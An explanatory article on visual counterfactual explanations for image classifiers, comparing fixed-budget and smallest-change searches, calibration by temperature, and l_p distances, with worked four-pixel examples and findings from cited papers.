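# Visual counterfactual explanations: changing an image within a fixed budget to move a classifier toward a target class

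## What is a visual counterfactual explanation?

A visual counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an image that shows what would move an image classifier toward a chosen class. An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) took a photograph of a cougar and searched, within a limit on the total change, for the altered version that would maximize a classifier's confidence in the class "cheetah". The classifier had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Beside the result they printed a difference map, which shows the altered image minus the original. The changes fell mainly on the animal under one way of measuring their size, but spread over the whole photograph under another.

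The altered photograph is the visual counterfactual, and "cheetah" is the target class. People make such images because reading a neural network's millions of parameters does not explain why it put a photograph in a particular class. A developer can look at what the search added and judge whether the classifier relies on features that belong to the class or on a spurious feature, such as a watermark that appeared in many training pictures. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) gives the example of a doctor, who could ask how an X-ray would need to look for the diagnosis to change.

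### Pixels, scores and confidences

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, called pixel values, between 0 (dark) and 1 (full brightness). A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers. Each such list is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space called image space.

The classifier computes one score for each class from the list and chooses the class with the highest score. Scores can be any real numbers, which makes them hard to read, so the softmax function turns them into confidences. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. The confidences are then positive, add up to 1, and serve as the probabilities that the classifier assigns to the classes.

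Raising the confidence for a class requires knowing which pixels to change and in which direction. The gradient of the score gives this information as a list with one entry per pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which the score rises when that value increases and all the others stay fixed. If the entry is positive, brightening the pixel raises the score; if it is negative, darkening the pixel does. If it is zero, a tiny change to the pixel has no effect.

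A classifier small enough to work out by hand makes this concrete. Its images have four grey pixels, x₁ to x₄, and it has two classes. The score for the target class is a weighted sum with weights (2, 1, 0, −2) and a bias, or constant term, of −2:

score = 2x₁ + 1x₂ + 0x₃ − 2x₄ − 2

Every pixel in the original image has the value 0.5, so the target score is 1 + 0.5 + 0 − 1 − 2 = −1.5. The other class's score stays at 0, so the two-class softmax reduces to the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), which gives the target class a confidence of 0.18. The classifier therefore chooses the other class, which has a confidence of 0.82. It switches to the target class when the target score rises above 0, where its confidence passes 0.5.

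The gradient of this score is the list of weights. Brightening the first pixel by 0.1 raises the score by 0.2, to −1.3, and the confidence to 0.21. Darkening the fourth pixel by 0.1 has the same effect, and changing the third pixel has none. Because the score is a weighted sum, its gradient is the same for every image. In a neural network, the gradient differs from image to image, so it predicts the effect of small changes only, and a search has to recompute it after each step.

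### The loan applicant and the closest possible world

*From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) traces counterfactual explanations to 2014 work by Martens and Provost on web pages, which explained why a classifier had labelled a page as adult content by finding words whose removal would undo the label. Image researchers adopted the version that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). That paper dealt with the European Union's data protection law and what an institution owes a person when a computer has decided that person's case. The inner workings of a large model are extremely difficult to explain to a layperson, and companies have reasons to keep them secret. Wachter and colleagues therefore proposed telling the person what would have changed the outcome, without explaining how the model works.

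Their example is a bank that refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year but would have granted it if the person had earned £45,000. In general form, the system returned p because the variables V had the values v. If V had had the values v′ and every other variable had stayed the same, the system would have returned p′. The four-pixel classifier fits this form. It returned a confidence of 0.18 because the pixels were (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). If they had been (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0), the score would have been 0.5 and the confidence 0.62.

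Many statements of this form are true at once. The pixels (1, 1, 0.5, 0.25) also give a score of 0.5, but reaching them means changing three pixels by a total of 1.25, while the first solution changes two pixels by a total of 1. Wachter and colleagues define the ideal counterfactual as the one that changes the values as little as possible and so describes the "closest possible world" in which the outcome differs.

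That phrase comes from philosophy, where a counterfactual is a sentence about what would happen if something were the case. In the account Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed in the late 1960s and early 1970s, such a sentence is true when its second half holds in all the closest worlds where its first half holds. Lewis measured closeness by similarity to the actual world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of working out what would happen if someone dropped a glass. We imagine a world much like ours in which the glass falls, and ignore worlds in which bubble wrap suddenly appears around it.

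Similarity has always been the weak point of the account. The encyclopedia repeats two sentences from the philosopher W. V. Quine. One says that if Caesar had been in command in the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb, and the other says he would have used catapults. Either can sound right, depending on whether the conversation is about Caesar's brutality or his choice of weapons. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that Lewis himself conceded this weakness. For a classifier, one can at least define similarity exactly. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) treats the possible inputs as the "worlds", so for images every point in image space is a world, the original photograph is the actual one, and closeness is a distance between two lists of pixel values. The calculation is then no longer vague, though somebody still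 has to choose the distance. Wachter and colleagues suggested a first choice for tables of personal data and expected users to refine it for each task.

They also had doubts about relying on the single closest world. It may differ from the actual world in a fact that the applicant cannot change, while a slightly more distant one differs in something the applicant can change. They therefore often preferred to offer several different counterfactuals. Images give another reason to offer several. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) shows a portrait that a classifier labels "blond". Darkening the hair changes the label to "non-blond", and so does adding a beard. A user who saw only the darker hair would conclude that the classifier works as it should.

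### A claim about the classifier's input

Wachter and colleagues based their definition on the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. Wachter and colleagues adapted this condition to say that q explains someone's belief in p if they would stop believing p if q were false, even if q is not a good reason to believe p. In their example, someone trusts a person for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust, although it has no bearing on whether the trust is deserved.

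The same holds for a classifier. Anyone with access to it can feed it the altered photograph and read off the confidence, so a counterfactual explanation needs no causal model of the world. Suppose the loan applicant reaches £45,000 by taking a second job. Their working hours change too, and perhaps their debts, and the bank's program may use those as well. The counterfactual leaves those changes out, because it concerns only what the program would return if one input were different and the others were the same. The word "counterfactual" has a more demanding meaning in causal inference. To say whether a patient would have recovered without a drug, a researcher needs assumptions about how the drug and the illness work, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without it.

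These explanations are easy to check, but they only describe the classifier. The image changed from a cougar to a cheetah is evidence about how one classifier turns pixel values into confidences, not about real cheetahs. If the classifier has learned to rely on a spurious feature, a correct counterfactual may well contain that feature.

### Changing the decision and strengthening it

Augustin and colleagues gave the definition that fits the cougar example. They fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest allowed distance between the changed image and the original, and look for the image within that distance that maximizes the classifier's confidence in the target class. The target can be any class, including the one the classifier already predicts.

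When the target differs from the current prediction, the visual counterfactual shows what would change the decision, or at least push it toward the target. When the target is the current prediction, it shows what would strengthen the decision. This second case still fits the general form above, because the pixels differ from the actual ones and the score p′ differs from p. For example, in the four-pixel classifier, setting the first pixel to 0 and the fourth to 1 lowers the score from −1.5 to −3.5, which raises the confidence for the class already predicted from 0.82 to 0.97.

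When a classifier is wrong, it is useful to change the image both toward the correct class and toward the class it wrongly predicted. Augustin and colleagues took a small picture of a dog that all the classifiers in their comparison misclassified. One row shows how the picture would have to change for each classifier to classify it as a dog, and a second row shows what would make the classifier more confident in its mistake, at budgets from 0.5 to 3. Across their examples from CIFAR10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, recognisable parts often emerged, such as pointed ears for cats, large eyes for cats and dogs, wheels for cars and trucks, and antlers for deer. These came from robust classifiers, whose predictions rarely change under small changes to the image. With an ordinarily trained classifier, the same search produced only fine-grained noise and very high confidence.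 This result is closely related to adversarial examples, which are images changed so slightly that people see the same object but the classifier's prediction changes.

Older tools for explaining classifiers leave the image as it is. A saliency map marks the pixels to which a classifier's output is most sensitive, or which mattered most to it. A feature attribution assigns each pixel or region a share of the output. *FiRe* (2026), a paper on a newer method for making visual counterfactuals, says that saliency maps identify regions associated with a prediction, while visual counterfactuals show what visual evidence would have to be different. A saliency map can mark a dog's head as important without indicating whether longer ears or larger eyes would have changed the result. Bender and colleagues add that some changes, such as those in colour or image quality, may not show up in an attribution.

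### Validity, closeness and realism

A horse would pass for a zebra if it had black and white stripes. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) introduces counterfactual reasoning with this example, which meets the paper's three criteria for a visual counterfactual. The first is validity: the classifier must assign the changed image to the target class, in this paper with high confidence, and adding stripes is enough to do that. The second is closeness: the change must be no larger than necessary, and here the rest of the horse stays the same. The third is realism, the degree to which the changed image resembles a natural one, and a striped horse looks natural because zebras exist. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023) adds diversity, the ability to produce several different valid counterfactuals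 for the same image.

For the four-pixel classifier, the image (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0) is valid, with a confidence of 0.62. The image (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is closer to the original but is not valid, with a confidence of 0.21. Realism does not apply to this example because there is no set of natural four-pixel images to compare these with.

Researchers disagree about which of the criteria belong to the definition. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) counts any image that changes the classification as a counterfactual explanation in principle, and treats closeness to the original as a measure of its quality. A search with a fixed budget instead guarantees closeness, but even the best image within the budget may not reach the target class. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds no single definition in the wider literature, only a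 shared aim of showing how a prediction can be changed.

None of the criteria is very useful alone. Any ordinary photograph of a cheetah is a valid and realistic answer to the question about the cougar, but everything in it is different, so nobody could tell which differences mattered to the classifier. Minimising the change can also give an unhelpful answer. Bender and colleagues imagine a portrait on the border between "smiling" and "serious", where the smallest change that alters the decision may be a faint mixture of unrelated pixels. They would prefer the mouth to change clearly and everything else to stay the same, even if the total change is larger.

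Realism is the easiest criterion to apply too strictly. Väth and colleagues want the changed image to be a realistic example of the target class, which rules out images that merely fool the classifier. But if a classifier recognises a kind of apple partly by a watermark, the image that exposes this fault is a picture of something else with lettering across it, which nobody would accept as a realistic apple. Bender and colleagues prefer a poor image that correctly reveals the features a classifier uses to a beautiful one that does not.

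## Why fix a budget instead of searching for the smallest change?

Any method for making visual counterfactuals has to trade validity (reaching the target class) against closeness to the original photograph. The further a search may move from the photograph, the more easily it reaches the target class, but the less the result resembles the original. A method can look for the smallest change that reaches the target class, minimise a weighted sum of the classifier's error and the distance, or set a maximum distance in advance and maximise the classifier's confidence in the target class within that limit.

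The smallest change to a photograph that alters a classifier's decision may be too faint to see. This is a problem for a developer, who already knows that some change will alter the decision and wants to see what kind of change the classifier responds to. The smallest change is more useful to a loan applicant, who cares only about the bank's decision. If they need an income of £45,000, hearing about £60,000 doesn't help them.

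### Three ways to set up the search

In the formulas below, x is the original image, z is a changed image, p(z) is the classifier's confidence that z belongs to the target class, and d(x, z) is the distance between the two images. Every pixel value of z must stay between 0 and 1.

*Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (2023) builds on the smallest-change search, which in its basic form is:

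minimise d(x, z) subject to p(z) ≥ τ

The threshold τ is often 0.5, the confidence at which the decision flips when there are two classes. With more classes, the decision flips when the target has the highest score, which can happen at a confidence below 0.5.

Wachter and colleagues used a weighted sum. They wrote f(z) for the model's output and y′ for the desired output, and put the weight λ on the squared error:

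minimise λ(f(z) − y′)² + d(x, z)

They solved this repeatedly, raising λ until the solution's output was close enough to the desired one. As λ grows, missing the desired output is penalized so heavily that distance matters only among the inputs that nearly achieve it, and the procedure approaches a smallest-change search. In one of their examples, a network estimated the risk of diabetes and the desired score was 0.5. According to one of the resulting explanations, a patient would have scored 0.51 with a two-hour serum insulin level of 154.3.

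If λ stays fixed, nothing forces the output to reach its goal. *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (2022) notes that the input found this way can be close to the original while its output is still far from the desired one. When Boreiko and colleagues restate the weighted sum for images, they put λ on the distance instead and measure the error by the negative logarithm of the confidence:

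minimise −log p(z) + λ d(x, z)

The term −log p(z) is 0 when the confidence is 1 and grows without limit as the confidence falls toward 0. A larger λ here keeps the image closer to the original, the opposite of its effect in Wachter and colleagues' formula.

The budget form of Augustin and colleagues has no weight:

maximise p(z) subject to ‖x − z‖₂ ≤ ε

The double bars with the subscript 2 stand for the l₂ distance, the straight-line distance between two points in image space. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in pixel values.

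### When the answers coincide

The smallest-change search and the budget search lead to the same images if both find the exact solution. Suppose the shortest change that brings the confidence to 0.57 has length 0.6. Then no image within a budget of 0.6 can have a confidence above 0.57. If one did, we could move it slightly back toward the original, keep the confidence at or above 0.57, and get a change shorter than 0.6, which contradicts the assumption. The argument only requires that the confidence varies without jumps, which holds for ordinary neural networks. A threshold τ and a budget ε therefore each pick a point on the same curve, which gives the highest confidence achievable at each distance.

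Minimizing the weighted sum also gives points on this curve, but it may miss some of them. If the error falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly as the distance grows, each budget has a matching λ. This happens when the error is a convex function of the image, meaning that the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. A neural network's error need not be convex. For example, the highest confidence reachable from a photograph might be 0.18 at distance 0, 0.30 at distance 1, and 0.90 at distance 2. The errors are then 1.71, 1.20 and 0.11. If λ is below about 0.80, the image at distance 2 has the smallest sum of the three, and if λ is above that, the unchanged photograph does. A budget of 1 selects the image at distance 1, but no value of λ does, even though the first features of the target class might appear in that image.

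In practice no search is exact. The budget problem for a neural network is non-convex, and Augustin and colleagues point out that earlier work showed it to be NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The searches follow gradients and can get stuck at an image that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. If a budget search gets stuck, it still returns an image within the budget, but the classifier's confidence in the target class is lower than it could have been. A smallest-change search that gets stuck still returns a valid image, but the size of the change is then only an upper limit on the smallest change.

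### The four-pixel classifier and the weight λ

The four-pixel classifier, with weights (2, 1, 0, −2) and bias −2, shows how the three searches differ. The original image, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), has a score of −1.5. The weights have length √(4 + 1 + 0 + 4) = 3, so the steepest change raises the score by 3 per unit of l₂ distance. This change brightens the first pixel, brightens the second by half as much, leaves the third alone and darkens the fourth by the same amount as it brightens the first.

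The smallest flip has to raise the score by 1.5, so its length is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. It produces the image (0.83, 0.67, 0.5, 0.17), where the score is 0 and the two classes are tied. A budget of 0.6 allows slightly more movement in the same direction, which produces (0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.1), with a score of 0.3 and a confidence of 0.57.

Suppose the search minimizes the weighted sum −log p + λ‖δ‖₂, where δ is the change to the image and λ is 2. Moving further in the best direction reduces −log p at a rate of 3(1 − p) per unit of distance and increases the distance term at a rate of 2. The sum decreases as long as 3(1 − p) is greater than 2, which is true until p reaches 1/3. The search stops there, after a distance of 0.27, and the classifier still chooses the other class.

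Doubling all the scores changes the weights to (4, 2, 0, −4) and the bias to −4. Every score keeps its sign, so every image keeps its class. But the error now falls at a rate of 6(1 − p), so with the same λ of 2, the search continues until p reaches 2/3. It moves a distance of 0.62 and flips the decision. The two classifiers agree on every image but receive different explanations, and only the second explanation reaches the target class.

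The budget search returns (0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.1) for both classifiers. Only the reported confidence differs, at 0.57 for the original classifier and 0.65 for the doubled one. The smallest flip is also the same for both. Getting the budget image from the weighted sum, however, requires a λ of about 1.28 before the doubling and 2.13 after it. Boreiko and colleagues chose the budget form because λ "has no direct interpretation". λ converts between logarithms of confidence and distances in image space, and the conversion depends on the scale of the classifier's scores.

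The example makes the budget look slightly better than it is because it has only two classes. With two classes, a higher score always means a higher confidence, so doubling the scores cannot change which image is best, but with three classes it can. Suppose the target leads both other classes by 1 point in one image, and leads one by 0.5 and the other by 3 in a second image. The confidences are 0.58 and 0.60, so the second image is better. After doubling, they are 0.79 and 0.73, so the first is better. The budget still limits both images to the same distance, but which one is best depends on the scale of the scores.

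Bringing both classifiers' confidences to a common scale first would stop the doubling from changing the weighted sum's answer, but λ also varies from image to image. Boreiko and colleagues tested weighted sums in a search that used an image generator. For one classifier, the best weight on the distance was 0.2 for turning a cougar into a cheetah and 0.025 for turning a fig into a pineapple. None of the weights they tried worked well for turning a coral reef into a valley. In their later paper on diffusion models, Augustin and colleagues also found no principled way to choose this weight. Instead, at each step they divided the gradient of the log-confidence and the gradient of the distance by their own lengths before weighting them, and one pair of weights then worked across images and classifiers. The difficulty of choosing λ is therefore a stronger argument against the plain weighted sum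 than against weighting in general.

### Reading and comparing budgets

A budget's size can be translated into changes to pixels. In the example of the misclassified dog, Augustin and colleagues used l₂ budgets of up to 3 on pictures with 3,072 pixel values. A budget of 3 is enough to change every value by about one twentieth of the range from dark to bright, or to turn at most three black pixels white.

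The same l₂ budget allows a smaller average change per value in a larger image. For photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 49 times as many values as images of 32 by 32, Augustin and colleagues multiplied their budgets by seven, to a maximum of 21. This keeps the average change per value the same, because the l₂ distance for a given average change grows with the square root of the number of values. Budgets in other distances need their own conversion.

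A common budget also makes it easier to compare target classes. Boreiko and colleagues changed a misclassified photograph of a coral reef toward "coral reef", "cliff", "valley" and "volcano", using the same series of budgets for each. They did the same with a fig and four other fruits. With the same budgets, differences between the resulting images come from the classifier and the target. A smallest-change search would have stopped at a different distance for each class, just after that class became the top prediction, and some images would have differed more only because the search had changed them more.

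Stopping as soon as the decision flips also means showing the image about which the classifier is least certain, with a confidence of 0.5 if there are two classes. A larger budget moves the image past this point. *Visual explanations for the detection of diabetic retinopathy from retinal fundus images* (Boreiko, Ilanchezian and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers that detect damage from diabetes in photographs of the back of the eye. For one photograph of a diseased eye, the classifier's confidence in disease was 0.95. Changing the photograph toward "healthy" with four budgets, from 0.1 to 0.4 in a distance that favours widespread changes, raised the confidence in "healthy" to 0.74, 0.95, 0.99 and 1.00. The smallest budget was more than enough to flip the decision, and with larger budgets the changes covered increasingly large areas of damaged tissue.

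The extra distance also has a drawback, because the search often hid the damage by painting artificial blood vessels over it, which is not what a healed eye looks like. A larger budget makes it easier to see what the classifier responds to, including changes that look wrong, but a viewer has to decide whether the vessels reveal a flaw in the classifier or are just the easiest way to cover a spot.

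*Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* still searches for the smallest change, but moves the counterfactual past the boundary by requiring the target output to hold for every point in a chosen region around it as well. For the four-pixel classifier, suppose the region contains all images within an l₂ distance of 0.1. The score must then be at least 0.3, so that a change of 0.1 in the worst direction cannot push it below 0. The smallest change that achieves this has length 0.6 and gives the same image as a budget of 0.6. Instead of choosing ε, one chooses how large a safety margin to require, and larger margins can lead to counterfactuals further from the original.

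### Strengthening the class already chosen

If the classifier already predicts the target class, the unchanged image satisfies the condition at distance 0, so a smallest-change search returns the original, which explains nothing. A fixed-budget search still works. With a budget of 0.6, it changes the four-pixel image to (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9) and raises the classifier's confidence in that class from 0.82 to 0.96.

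One could improve the smallest-change search by requiring a higher confidence, such as 0.95. The four-pixel image would then have to move 0.48. But such a threshold stops being useful when the confidence is close to 1. For the same diseased eye, Boreiko, Ilanchezian and colleagues also looked for changes that would make the classifier more confident of disease. The confidence rose from 0.95 to 1.00, to two decimal places, with the smallest of the four budgets and stayed there with the other three, but the images showed more and more new areas of damage. A search that stopped at a threshold would have shown only the first of these images, and judging by confidence alone, all four would have seemed alike.

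In another eye, the search added signs of disease where the original had none. The paper treats this as evidence that the classifier had learned what such damage looks like, because the new damage fit naturally into the picture. A change toward "healthy" cannot provide this useful kind of evidence, since removing damage only requires the classifier to react to what is already there.

### Why confidences need calibrating

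In the four-pixel example, the budget image had a confidence of 0.57 under one classifier and 0.65 under another that made identical decisions. Somebody might take the higher number to mean stronger evidence in the image. Before comparing confidences, one has to calibrate the classifiers, which means adjusting each so that its confidence matches how often it is right. When a calibrated classifier chooses a class with a confidence of 0.8, it should be right about 80% of the time.

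Augustin et al. and Boreiko et al. both divided all scores by a single adjustable number, the temperature T, before applying the softmax function. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence of an overconfident classifier, and one below 1 raises the confidence of an underconfident classifier. For example, setting T to 0.5 doubles all the scores. The class with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

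Augustin and colleagues tried 500 temperatures for each classifier and kept the one with the smallest expected calibration error. To compute this error, they sorted test images into bins by confidence and took the absolute difference between the average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin. They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to bins with more images.

The corrections were large. On the small pictures of CIFAR10, an ordinarily trained classifier was overconfident, and a temperature of 1.61 reduced its calibration error from 4.8% to 0.7%. Their own robust classifier had learned to give low confidences to pictures outside the ten classes, and had also become underconfident about pictures inside them. A temperature of 0.43 reduced its error from 26.1% to 4.6%. Without the adjustment, a comparison of the two would have greatly understated the robust classifier's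 confidence in its counterfactuals. Boreiko and colleagues found the same tendency on ImageNet, where they set the temperature to 1.16 for an ordinary network and to 0.72 for the robust one they used for most of their examples.

Calibration holds on average for a certain mixture of pictures, and altered photographs may not belong to that mixture. Augustin and colleagues report that one adversarially trained classifier had a calibration error of 1.1% on ordinary test pictures, but 24.2% when half the pictures came from outside the ten classes and carried random labels. With the same change, the error of their own classifier, before any adjustment, fell from 20.0% to 6.6%. A calibrated confidence of 0.9 for a visual counterfactual therefore does not mean a 90% chance that a person would see the target class in it, but calibrated confidence does allow a fairer comparison between classifiers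 than raw confidence.

### Targets out of reach

The main drawback of a fixed budget is that the result may not be valid. With a budget of 0.4, the best four-pixel image has a confidence of 0.43, and the classifier still chooses the other class. A successful smallest-change search always ends in the target class.

The problem is worst when the target looks nothing like the original. Boreiko and colleagues showed altered photographs to 18 machine learning researchers and asked which were realistic, which had meaningful features of the target class and which had subtle but understandable changes. Among the worst-rated was a photograph of a paddle changed toward "bearskin", the tall fur hat worn by ceremonial guards. The search could not make this change within the budget using any of the three distances they tried. Another example was a soccer ball meant to become a tennis ball. Its pixels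 were mostly pure black or pure white, and turning them yellow would have exceeded the largest budget.

Someone who sees only the failed image cannot tell whether the classifier has learned bearskins poorly or the budget was too small. Boreiko and colleagues mention both possibilities, along with spurious features, and attribute these limitations to imperfect classifiers rather than to a failure of visual counterfactuals. That explanation is hard to accept for the budget, because the researchers chose its size, and even a perfect classifier could not turn the soccer ball into a convincing tennis ball within it.

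Low confidence in the target class can be a sign that a counterfactual isn't valid. In the soccer ball example, confidence stayed below 80% even with the largest budget, while valid counterfactuals typically reached 97% or more after calibration. But invalid counterfactuals can also get high confidence. Augustin and colleagues found a few photographs of house numbers in which the budget was too small to draw the target digit, but their classifier still became highly confident. In larger photographs, faint outlines of the target object painted over the existing scene sometimes received extremely high confidence.

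Choosing related classes avoids many of these cases. For most of their ImageNet examples, Boreiko and colleagues picked a target from the same small group as the original class in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, so a fruit became another fruit. Some of these changes were still nearly impossible within the budget, but in 32-by-32-pixel images the budget was often large enough to turn a deer into a bird or a ship into a cat.

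For the distant targets, a smallest-change search would return a large distance instead of a failed image. That distance is useful information that a single image made within a fixed budget does not provide. *RAT* (2025), a paper on detecting a classifier's mistakes, measures how far each image is from the nearest point at which the classifier's decision changes. For the four-pixel image, this distance is 0.5. Misclassified images tended to have smaller distances than correctly classified ones, and on many benchmarks the distance predicted mistakes better than other common measures of confidence.

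### Several budgets, or a confidence threshold

No theory gives the right value for the budget ε. Boreiko and colleagues chose values that, on average, gave high confidence in the target class and visible, meaningful changes. They found that these values worked for most images, but some needed only a subtle change and others a large change of colour or shape. They think it is best to let the viewer adjust the budget and watch the image change. In their paper, they instead printed a row of images with increasing budgets, as Augustin and colleagues had done.

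For the four-pixel classifier, such a row looks like this:

| Budget ε | Best image | Confidence | Confidence with doubled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0.63, 0.57, 0.5, 0.37) | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | (0.77, 0.63, 0.5, 0.23) | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | (0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | (1, 0.87, 0.5, 0) | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 1.0 | (1, 1, 0.5, 0) | 0.73 | 0.88 |

The row gives most of the information that a search for the smallest change would. The decision flips between budgets of 0.4 and 0.6, and a finer series would narrow this to 0.5. The row also shows where a larger budget stops helping. At 0.8 the first and fourth pixels have reached the ends of their range, and at 1.0 the second has too, so no budget can bring the confidence above 0.73. With a neural network the limits are less exact, because a search may miss the best image at some budgets.

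A user who has to check hundreds of photographs may want just one image for each instead of a row. A simple rule is to fix a list of budgets and a required confidence, for example 0.9, and keep the image from the smallest budget that reaches that confidence. For the diseased eye that became healthy, this would select the second of the four images, with a confidence of 0.95. The rule adapts the budget to the photograph and keeps the distance readable, but its result again depends on the scale of the scores, so the classifier has to be calibrated first. For example, if the required confidence is 0.8, the rule returns an image at a budget of 0.8 for the doubled four-pixel classifier and none for the original.

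*FiRe* returns to the idea of searching for the smallest change. It alters the image using an image generator, in at most 15 steps, and stops as soon as the classifier's confidence in the target class reaches 0.85. The paper calls the result the earliest sufficient counterfactual. It is the first image in the sequence to reach that confidence, but need not be the closest such image to the original. The objective also includes weighted penalties for departing from the original, so the method combines a threshold with a weighted sum.

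The paper tested early stopping on photographs of faces by adding or removing a smile. With or without early stopping, 99.9% of the images reached the target class. Early stopping reduced the average number of unrelated facial attributes that changed from 1.42 to 1.22. It also lowered the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how closely the altered images as a group resemble real photographs, from 3.47 to 1.98 (lower is better). Part of this second improvement may come from the measure itself, because, as Boreiko and colleagues point out, a method that barely alters real test photographs will score well on it. A smile is also a small, local change, which makes it an easier case for a stopping rule than a paddle and a bearskin.

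## How should the size of a change be measured, and how is the best image within the budget found?

A budget of 12 has meaning only for a particular measure of distance between images. The choice of distance affects how the change looks, since one distance leads to a few brightly coloured dots and another to a faint change across the whole photograph. It also determines how to search for the best image within the budget, because the fastest methods work for only a few distances.

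### Adding up the changes to single pixels

The l_p distances are a family of ways to combine the changes to individual pixel values into one number. For an image with d pixel values, the distance between the original x and the changed image z is

‖x − z‖_p = (|x₁ − z₁|^p + |x₂ − z₂|^p + … + |x_d − z_d|^p)^(1/p)

With p = 2, this is the straight-line distance used so far. With p = 1, it is the sum of the absolute changes. As p grows, the largest change counts for more, and the limiting case, l_∞, is the largest absolute change to any one value.

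Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives an l_p distance of 1 for every p. Spreading the same total change over 100 values, at 0.01 each, still gives an l_1 distance of 1, but an l_1.5 distance of 0.22, an l_2 distance of 0.1 and an l_∞ distance of 0.01. Small changes spread over many values therefore use less of the budget as p increases, while a smaller p favours changing few values.

The four-pixel classifier, with weights (2, 1, 0, −2), needs its score raised by 1.5 to flip. The smallest change that does this depends on the distance:

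| Distance | Smallest change that flips the decision | Its size |
|---|---|---|
| l_1 | (0.375, 0, 0, −0.375) | 0.75 |
| l_1.5 | (0.35, 0.09, 0, −0.35) | 0.58 |
| l_2 | (0.33, 0.17, 0, −0.33) | 0.50 |
| l_∞ | (0.3, 0.3, 0, −0.3) | 0.30 |

Under l_1, only the first and fourth pixels change, because changing either by 0.1 raises the score by 0.2, while changing the second by 0.1 would raise it by only 0.1. The table splits the total change of 0.75 evenly between the first and fourth pixels, but any other split works too, provided neither changes by more than 0.5, which would take it outside the range from 0 to 1. Under l_∞, every pixel that affects the score changes by the same amount. The third pixel doesn't affect the score, but it could also change by up to 0.3 without increasing the distance.

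Between these extremes, the best change to each pixel is proportional to the size of its gradient entry raised to the power 1/(p − 1), as long as no pixel reaches the end of its range. The power is 1 for l_2 and 2 for l_1.5. A pixel whose gradient is a tenth of another's changes a tenth as much under l_2 and a hundredth as much under l_1.5.

This matters in a photograph because many pixel values have small gradients. Suppose an animal covers 10,000 pixel values with a gradient of 1 each, and the background has 140,000 values with a gradient of 0.1 each. The background then receives 58% of the total change under l_2, but only 12% under l_1.5.

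### Dots, tints and a compromise

Boreiko and colleagues compared three distances on ImageNet, using an adversarially trained classifier. They changed a misclassified photograph of a dung beetle toward the correct class. With l_1, single pixels took on extreme, unnatural colours. With l_2, the background changed too. With l_1.5, the changes were sparse and mostly on the beetle, so the paper proposes l_1.5 as a compromise.

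For their measurements they set the budgets at 400 for l_1, 50 for l_1.5 and 12 for l_2. These budgets allow different amounts of change. In a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the l_1 budget can change 400 values from 0 to 1, or every value by 0.003. The l_1.5 budget can change about 350 values from 0 to 1, or every value by 0.018, and the l_2 budget can change 144 values from 0 to 1, or every value by 0.031. Each result below therefore applies to a distance at its particular budget, and might have been different at another.

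To check where the changes fell, Boreiko and colleagues used 2,048 photographs in which the outline of a single object was already marked. In one of them, they changed a Samoyed, a white dog, into a Pomeranian. The average distance of the changes from the dog was 0.04 pixels with l_1, 2.85 with l_1.5 and 77.82 with l_2. Using l_1 barely changed the background, but the classifier's confidence in the Pomeranian class reached only 0.33, compared with 0.94 for l_1.5 and 0.99 for l_2.

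They also measured how well the changed area matched the object. They took the most heavily changed pixels that together made up 95% of the change, then divided the area these pixels shared with the object by the total area covered by the two. A perfect match would score 1. The averages were 0.05 for l_1, 0.38 for l_1.5 and 0.35 for l_2. l_1 scored low because it changed too little of the object. l_1.5 scored only slightly higher than l_2, although only 57% of the l_2 change fell on the object. A perfect match is not necessarily the goal, since turning one animal into another may require a larger outline.

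How sparse a change should be depends on the class. In *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) used l_1 and l_2 as penalties in a method that also filters the image through a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. They found that l_1 gave more local edits, which suit a smile, while signs of age cover more of the face. On ImageNet, they changed zebras into sorrels (reddish-brown horses) and vice versa. The classifier assigned the target class to 81% of the results with l_2 but only 47% with l_1. Stripes cover the whole animal, so a penalty that favours small areas suits this change poorly, although a different weight on l_1 might have narrowed the gap.

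Another approach keeps the l_1 budget but limits how much any single value may change. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, added such a cap to three methods for producing adversarial examples and tested 18 combinations of method, ordinarily trained classifier and image set. Caps of at most 32/255, about an eighth of the range from dark to bright, preserved a median of 97% of the original success rate. The largest single change fell by a median of 80%, and the effective number of changed values nearly tripled. Attacks on these classifiers thus rarely need the large changes to a few pixels that l_1 searches tend to make.

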